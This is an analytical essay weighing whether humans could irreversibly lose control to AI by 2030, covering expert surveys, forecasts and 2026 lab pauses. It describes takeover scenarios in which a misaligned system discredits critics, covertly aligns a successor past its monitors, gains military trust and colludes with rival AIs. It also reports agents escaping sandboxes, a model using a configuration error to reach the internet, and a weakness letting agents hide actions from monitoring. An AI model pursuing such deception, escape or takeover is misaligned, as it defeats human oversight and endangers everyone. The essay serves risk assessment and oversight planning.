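A misaligned system might not need to govern anything at first. Kokotajlo points out that it could win by neutralizing the people who would oppose it, because its position would then improve with time. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, the system would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Eminent people would probably already be saying so.

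One reader, Matthew Barnett, noted that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer raised output in the long run but could reduce it at first, because companies had to pay for restructuring. Narayanan and Kapoor use similar history to argue that AI's effects will be slow. This history supports their view of the economy, but it also means that years of ordinary growth figures would be poor evidence that nothing dangerous was happening.

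Kokotajlo says the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up, though he thinks most of the risk is in the cases where it comes earlier. Christiano was not convinced when they discussed the essay. He expected growth to accelerate first, because he thought companies could develop AI products quickly enough to change the economy in the months or years before much better systems appeared.

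Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. To finish by the end of 2030, such a doubling would have to be starting already. Christiano now sees a high risk of a takeover by November 2029, which is hard to reconcile with a four-year doubling coming first. Anyone who expects a point of no return around 2030 probably can't rely on growth figures for advance warning.

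### How far the age of conquest supports the argument

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. He thinks the question of which culture would dominate the world was open in the year 1000 but largely settled by 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution.

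Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison and says that other cases might fit AI better. He also says he takes seriously an objection Christiano had to it. At least one important difference is that Spain could lose an entire expedition and still have the farms, shipyards and people to send another. An AI system in 2030 would depend on people, including those it was trying to overpower, for its electricity, its chips and the repair of its machines.

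Most European colonies in Asia and Africa regained their independence in the 20th century, so European rule there was reversible even though it had looked secure for generations. In much of the Americas, disease and settlement had changed who lived there, and independence did not undo that. This history is good evidence that conquest can come before economic growth, but it also suggests that conquest becomes permanent mainly when the conquerors replace the people they defeat.

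### From a choice in 2027 to a takeover in 2030

In the race ending, one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, humans begin to lose control before AI has transformed the economy. In October 2027, researchers at a fictional American company warn that its best AI system is probably misaligned. The company keeps using the system because a Chinese rival is close behind. AI systems don't seize power openly until 2030, and the steps in the story require very different physical resources.

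| Step in the race ending | What it assumes about people and AI | What it needs in the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027: the company keeps using the system | Leaders fear losing the race more than they fear the system | Nothing new |
| Late 2027: the system designs a successor that serves its goals | It can align a successor, and its monitors miss this | Nothing new |
| 2028: the successor advises the government and the military | Officials soon trust a very new system | Access to military plans and networks |
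| 2028–2029: robot factories spread | Governments waive ordinary rules, and people supply labor | Factories and robots that multiply very fast |
| 2029: American and Chinese systems collude | Both are misaligned, and both governments trust them | Influence over both militaries |
| 2030: AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | It no longer needs people | Robots that can run power plants and chip factories |

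No physical limit prevents the first two steps. They depend on the control premise, and the evidence from 2026 makes them easier to imagine than when the story came out.

Military access is harder for an AI system to gain, because a contract to supply chatbots or planning software gives it no authority over weapons, and armed forces have strong reasons to test anything that could fail in combat. But an arms race is the situation most likely to make officials hurry. In the story, they hand over the military gradually. The system gives excellent advice, so people come to rely on it, and each extension of its role looks reasonable at the time.

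The need for robots is the weakest part of this scenario if it has to happen by 2030. Suppose the world has 100,000 suitable robots at the start of 2028, and AI needs 10 million before it can do without human workers. Both numbers are invented, and the second may be much too low. The number of robots would still have to double every four and a half months to reach 10 million by mid-2030. If AI needed 100 million, the number would have to double every three months. Even sales of AI chips double only about every nine months, and some of the world's richest companies are racing to buy them.

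The AI Futures Project concedes that there are more barriers to using AI in industry, especially where it requires new robots and refitted factories, but thinks they can be overcome once AI helps with the engineering and the bureaucracy. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes one step toward this, NVIDIA software that lets physical robots run their own experiments and learn from them, much as AI agents do on computers, though he calls the process crude. Forecasts about robots have failed before. Mounk recalls a well-known Silicon Valley figure pointing at a field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

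A shortage of robots would make human extinction by 2030 much less likely, since an AI that killed its human workers would soon lose its power supply. The shortage would do less to prevent disempowerment. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and an AI that controlled money, communications and the security forces could likewise have people do the physical work, many of whom might not know that their orders came from an AI.

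The long interval between the choice and the takeover gives people many chances to discover the deception. If they had a constant 5% chance each month of discovering and stopping it, they would have about a 79% chance of succeeding within 30 months. But the system in the story spends those months gaining trust. If the monthly chance started at 5% and shrank by a tenth each month, their chance of succeeding within 30 months would be only about 38%, and most of that would come in the first year. So a permanent loss of control along this route depends more on how quickly the system can discredit its critics in 2028 than on how many machines it commands in 2030.

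### Losing influence by degrees

Humans could also lose control without an AI takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to answer to the people who filled them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens more easily, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

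The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed many workers could spend more on political influence, and AI-produced media could make the new arrangement seem natural. A company or country that held back might lose out to rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible even if AI improves only gradually and no system ever seizes power.

This process would have to move much faster than it has so far to become irreversible by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil essay cites an estimate that Americans were using generative AI in 0.5–3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. If that share doubled every year, the low estimate would reach 32% by August 2030, and the high estimate would pass 50% by August 2028. So the amount of use doesn't rule out an early date. But workers who use AI still pay taxes and can still go on strike. Narayanan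 says the number of employed software engineers is still growing, although AI has advanced furthest in their profession.

As long as AI systems obey their owners, much of what looks like power passing from people to AI is power passing from most people to a few. That could be terrible for everyone else, and it might last a long time. But the owners could still change their orders, and other people could try to make them do so. Neither would be possible if nobody controlled the AI systems.

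Institutions that are slow to adopt AI would also be slow to stop relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in AI as Normal Technology that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, though the downsides of not modernizing have become obvious. Governments that modernize this slowly will probably take a long time to hand essential work to AI. Once they have done so and the people who knew the old methods have retired, they may take just as long to take it back. The handover could well be under way by 2030, but it is unlikely to be irreversible by then unless automated research greatly speeds up everything else.

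### Degrees of loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, have proposed a scale that helps to separate a serious incident from a permanent loss. They plotted 12 scenarios from the research literature by severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic damage as a rough measure of both, and arrived at three degrees:

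- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a deviation, because it fell far short of a national emergency and people ended it within days. A bounded loss could be a catastrophe without being a point of no return, so someone who predicts that AI will cause a disaster by 2030 may be right even if people later regain control.

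Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their scale because it is too uncertain for their method, so the case that matters most here, a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive, would fit none of the three degrees. The scale also measures damage, which is a late sign that control has been lost. In *AI 2027*, the company's decision in October 2027 harms nobody on the day, so it would not appear on the scale.

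Stix and colleagues' idea of a "state of vulnerability" comes closer. Society enters this state when AI systems have, or could get, enough ability, access and permission to cause a loss of control if triggered. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger completely. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state eventually unless people strategically manage the pressures toward wider use. They give no date or probability.

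A state of vulnerability comes before the point of no return, because people could still leave it by taking permissions away from AI systems. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and preparing emergency plans. These measures are easiest to adopt now, while few essential services would fail if a company suddenly cut off its agents.

### What could keep a loss reversible

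Slow adoption offers a protection that Narayanan and Kapoor's critics tend to overlook. If AI runs little of the economy, a government can shut down every large data center and most people will still have food, water and electricity. Reversing a loss of control therefore causes less disruption the earlier the loss happens, provided that people know about it and agree to act. Kokotajlo may well be right that people could lose influence before growth speeds up, but for that loss to last, the AI system would have to hide it or persuade people not to respond.

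Cutting the power would work best against training. The largest training runs need so much electricity that nobody could easily hide them. Running a finished model takes far less. Chan and colleagues estimate that even one percent of the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could support the equivalent of 200,000 AI researchers. If a system had copied itself to rented computers in several countries, shutting down its developer's data centers wouldn't be enough to stop it. This is one reason to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

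Chips would limit AI for longer. New chip factories take so long to build that any system that gained power in 2030 would depend on existing factories and their workers well into the 2030s. Those workers could stop work, but they would need to know that something was wrong and trust one another enough to act together. A persuasive system would have a strong incentive to prevent both.

Competition among AI systems offers little safety unless some of the systems are still reliably obedient and could help people regain control. Kokotajlo notes that the European empires fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else, and he expects misaligned systems to share an interest in silencing the people who want them switched off.

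Publicly available models could help people defend against a runaway AI system. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can use. If that continues, defenders facing a single runaway system would have tools almost as good as its own. But public availability also makes some losses of control harder to undo, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

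Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from attacks. Software that finds security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and it has helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems better. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so suppliers can screen orders and governments can track dangerous substances. These measures would obstruct the last step of *AI 2027* whoever was behind the attack. But Kapoor and Narayanan designed the approach with human attackers in mind, and they acknowledge that governments have done little of this so far.

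An intelligence explosion would also weaken the protection that open models give. If open models were four months behind the leading models, a company that sped up its research tenfold and kept the results private would make as much progress as now takes 40 months by the time outsiders reproduced its last public model. Forty months is about the time between the release of GPT-4 and the summer of 2026.

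## What do expert surveys and forecasting panels expect, and how accurate have they been?

None of the main surveys or forecasting panels has covered a point of no return by 2030. Their questions have mostly been about when machines will match humans and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The answers are only indirect evidence about the 2030 claim, and rewording a question can shift the forecast dates by decades.

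### When researchers expect machines to do everything

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI venues. For the latest, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of them answered, about 10%, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers predate the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

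The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because it covers physical as well as mental work. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds of reaching it by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

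These dates may not match any individual respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that both steps require judgment. For example, if half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2090, the average of their curves would stay at 50% for sixty years, and any year in between could count as the group's median.

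A median date also doesn't show how much of the probability falls in earlier years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, produced a combined forecast of a 10% chance of extremely capable AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the forecast implies a 16% chance by 2030, even though the median date is 2047.

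### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asked in 2023 when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, the latter 69 years later than for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap was still 56 years in the latest round, with every task in 2042 and every occupation in 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and phrasing may explain part of it.

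Changing the question's wording lowers the probability respondents give for 2030 from about 16% to well under 10%. Neither version fits the 2030 claim well, because AI research is one occupation, and a company could automate it long before anyone could automate nursing or plumbing. The gap mainly suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast and form one in response to the question.

### Extinction or disempowerment

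The most widely quoted result comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. AI Impacts set no deadline for this question, so someone who thinks the disaster would come in 2029 and someone who thinks it would come in 2150 could both answer 10%.

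The doubling of the median probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median a lot. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the median could have stayed at or near its old value.

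AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the different versions of the question got similar answers in 2023. The median was 5% on all but one, which asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems leading to the same outcome and had a median of 10%. That event is narrower than AI causing the outcome in any way, so it can't be more likely. The medians could still come out this way because different people answered the two versions, which suggests that a five-point difference is too small to mean much.

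Accounts of the survey result often leave out half of the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, described it on television as roughly a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building it" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Respondents' estimates also included futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control, the outcome most relevant to a point of no return.

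People who chose to attend a talk on the subject gave much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question asked before a Harvard event. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, but they think the self-selected audience also explains much of the difference.

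### AGI in 2028, 2032 or 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor.

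In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

News reports often leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039. Their overall chance wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057, because they also see a 20% chance that AGI won't happen this century.

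That 20% is roughly the highest probability such a person can give to an intelligence explosion before 2030, because if automated researchers produced superintelligence by then, AGI would presumably have arrived too, and most panelists would notice. Automated AI research without an explosion could be more likely than that, because it requires AI to master only one occupation. An AI company might also be willing to pay more than five times a researcher's salary for a good enough system.

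As of 26 July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, gave much earlier dates. About 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system in October 2032. The easier milestone requires a single system to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on school-level mathematics and reading puzzles, and learn an old video game. The harder one adds tasks such as assembling a model car. Neither requires the system to do AI research, and a system could reach the easier milestone without threatening human control.

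The publication Cybernews got even earlier answers when it polled 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. It defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, though 52% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These answers are compatible with the panel's 2050 date, because a system can be good at a wide range of tasks without beating top professionals in every office job.

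The way a panel settles its questions can also mislead people. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the "rapid" one. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most panelists would not choose that scenario. The institute changed its wording after criticism from the forecaster titotal, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

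### What the surveys imply about 2030

In late spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separates this from a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The median superforecaster gave it 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% by the same years.

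The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet came closer to asking about a point of no return when it surveyed 50 researchers and experts on extinction "or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future" by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

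| Source | Event | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI directly kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030 | Experts 0.3%, superforecasters 0.1% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |
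| Cybernews, October 2026 | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity | Within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible |

The questions either are about a point of no return for human control or have a deadline near 2030, but none does both. "Very plausible" also can't be read as a probability, since someone could call a disaster very plausible while giving it a 5% chance.

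The institute's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. That estimate covers deaths that follow an earlier loss of control, such as a point of no return in 2029 that kills nobody until 2045. Someone with the median expert's views can therefore give at most a 5% chance to a point of no return by 2030 that leads to deaths on this scale by 2100. The estimate doesn't limit the chance of a point of no return that doesn't cause deaths on this scale.

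Both groups roughly doubled their odds of catastrophe when the institute told them to assume rapid progress. If the same doubling applied to their 2030 forecasts, the median expert would still put the odds below 1%. Christiano's September estimate of a catastrophic loss of control within three years was 15%. So a good part of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what capable systems would do and how many people would die, and would remain even if both sides agreed on how fast AI will progress.

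### What 25 researchers said about automated AI research

Interviews can reveal views that a percentage doesn't capture. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked them how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and how worried they were about this compared with other AI risks. The prepared questions did not call for a probability or a date.

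Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the potential constraint cited most often. The usual concern was that automated research would make every other AI risk arrive sooner, and 17 interviewees feared that laws and institutions would fall behind. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

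Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's coding agents to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought models could already produce plenty of ideas and the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

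### Forecasts that were too slow

When the institute opened its spring survey, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, so most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had already occurred.

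A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would have meant a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's oldest trend. The panel's longer-term forecast implied even slower growth. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two answers imply that growth would almost stop after 2026.

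The best models' 80% horizon may already have passed eight hours. Their 50% horizon was roughly a working week in METR's November tests, and if the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, it is close to eight hours.

The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

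People close to the work made this error too. One of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away and planned on one doubling every four months. That pace would have put the 40-hour horizon in spring 2027, at least several months too late if METR's November results are right. Cotra's January forecasts had also proved too slow by March.

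Repeated surveys show a similar drift. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in each of three successive rounds. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests they are reacting too slowly. But three is a short run. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would move the date earlier one time in eight. The surveys also reached different people each time, so some of the drift may reflect who answered.

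### Forecasts that were too early

Confident predictions of human-level AI have a much worse record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year Good, in the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

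In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. In *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. He suggests this is because jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, not because radiologists still beat AI at some identified skill. If so, AI researchers may also remain necessary after AI can do every task they are known to do.

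These failures are a reason to start from a low probability. Suppose ten earlier experts had confidently predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades and all ten had been wrong. A standard rule for such records, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives the next such prediction a one in twelve chance of being right. Evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the prediction is right as if it is wrong would raise that to about 31%. Today's forecasters have years of data on the length of tasks AI can do, while Simon had a few impressive programs and no measured trend. How much the data strengthens their case depends on whether the trend, if it continued, would lead to the event they predict.

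The history also gives less support than one might think to the surveys that expect slower progress. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) collected decades of predictions and found that over a third put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts were no more consistent than anyone else. AI Impacts' latest median was 18 years away when the respondents gave it, and the institute's date of 2050 was 24 years away. Both fall in the range that people have favored since the field began, while a forecast for 2027 falls outside it.

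On the other hand, the expected date has stopped moving later, so it is getting closer as the years pass. More than a decade ago, experts polled for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. AI Impacts' last two medians are in the same decade, though it used a different definition and asked different people.

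### The scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. The *AI 2027* team, which he leads, credits it with anticipating models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power when models answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports. All of these came true. The team's assessment isn't independent, but few people were predicting this combination in 2021.

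His story also got some things clearly wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He was less accurate about society's response to AI than about the technology. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to break the internet into separate ideological territories. People live in information bubbles, but the separation is not as complete as he described.

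The 2021 story ends before any AI system takes over research or escapes control, so its success is little evidence for his present forecasts about those steps, on which the 2030 claim mainly depends. There is also a selection effect, since people remember this essay because it held up and have forgotten most of the others. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, has so far predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred.

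### Who gets asked, and what they stand to gain

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reaches too few people at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. The remaining respondents may not have used the most capable systems. In Field and colleagues' interviews, half of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected companies with models that can do AI research to use them only internally. If they are right, outside experts will know less about the state of the art each year.

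A 10% response rate also raises the worry that people alarmed about AI are more willing to fill in a long survey about it. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. That reduces the concern for groups the researchers could identify, such as people in a given country or career stage, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't.

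Company staff see more, but they aren't a neutral sample either. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading AI companies, and skeptical interviewees pointed out that these companies need to impress investors. Academics face pressures too. One professor said that academics mistake a lack of criticism for a lack of knowledge, and a PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Field and colleagues' own sample is also skewed, because they found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through an AI safety program.

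The nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

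The most prominent forecasters of early dates are also closely connected. Mother Jones points out that Cotra and Christiano are married, and both they and Kokotajlo's group have drawn on METR's findings about Anthropic. Several alarming forecasts based on the same report should count for little more than one forecast.

Superforecasters have no obvious stake in the answer, and they earned their reputation on questions that have since been resolved. In an earlier study by the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and AI experts gave 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. In 2026 the figures were 2.4% and 5%. The gap narrowed because the experts' figure was lower, but they were not the same experts. Superforecasters' skill is hard to transfer to this question because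 they practiced on events that resolve within months or a few years and resemble earlier events. Their horizon forecast this spring was barely more accurate than the experts'.

It seems reasonable to trust company staff most on what their systems can do now, if they publish enough for others to check. Access to these systems helps them much less in judging whether people could control a superintelligence, because nobody has seen one.

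### Why the disagreement persists

Experts disagree widely even within one panel, and a median alone would hide this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question on whether AI will, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the probability at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

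Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of such disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the arguments in each pair conflicted.

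About 82% of those pairs contradicted each other outright, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs. The opposing speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what AI can do today and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure could not be undone.

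Podcast guests aren't a random sample, and Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people made in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them. Three quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to fill in. But the finding fits the institute's surveys, in which respondents gave low odds of catastrophe even when told to assume rapid progress.

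More news about the latest model may not bring people together if they agree about the present but differ about causes. The institute tested this by asking people worried about AI and skeptics to work through their disagreement. The median pair started 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

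## Could a deliberate slowdown move the date?

The forecasts with the shortest timelines cover only the case where nobody tries to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and Jurkovic's roughly even odds apply only without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Turning either into an overall prediction requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how much it would help. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a point of no return by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down, and 20% if companies or governments do. The overall figure is 41% if a slowdown has a 30% chance, and 29% if it has a 70% chance. Two people who accept the same conditional forecast could easily differ by that much because they disagree about how likely a slowdown is.

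In 2026, AI companies began to pause some of their own work, after years in which there was little reason to expect a slowdown. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

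### What the companies paused

OpenAI acted first, after the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the pause did not halt all research.

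A second, wider pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defenses. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

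Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

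Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks in August. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, and said that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next flagship model in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Dozens of engineers who were making the models more capable have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

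More chips could make up for another part of the delay. If Anthropic's computing power grows fourfold a year, as its spending on computing has, it would grow by about 17% in six weeks. A training run planned for three months could then finish about 13 days sooner, recovering almost a third of the six-week delay.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at the company, they would have moved a 2028 forecast by less than a month. The pauses are better evidence that a company can stop dangerous work at short notice than that it can hold back for a year. OpenAI chose the length of each pause, and no rival had to stop with it.

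### From separate pauses to common rules

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that there was no formal agreement to slow down. Several ideas were under discussion, including a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release and "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of an open letter.

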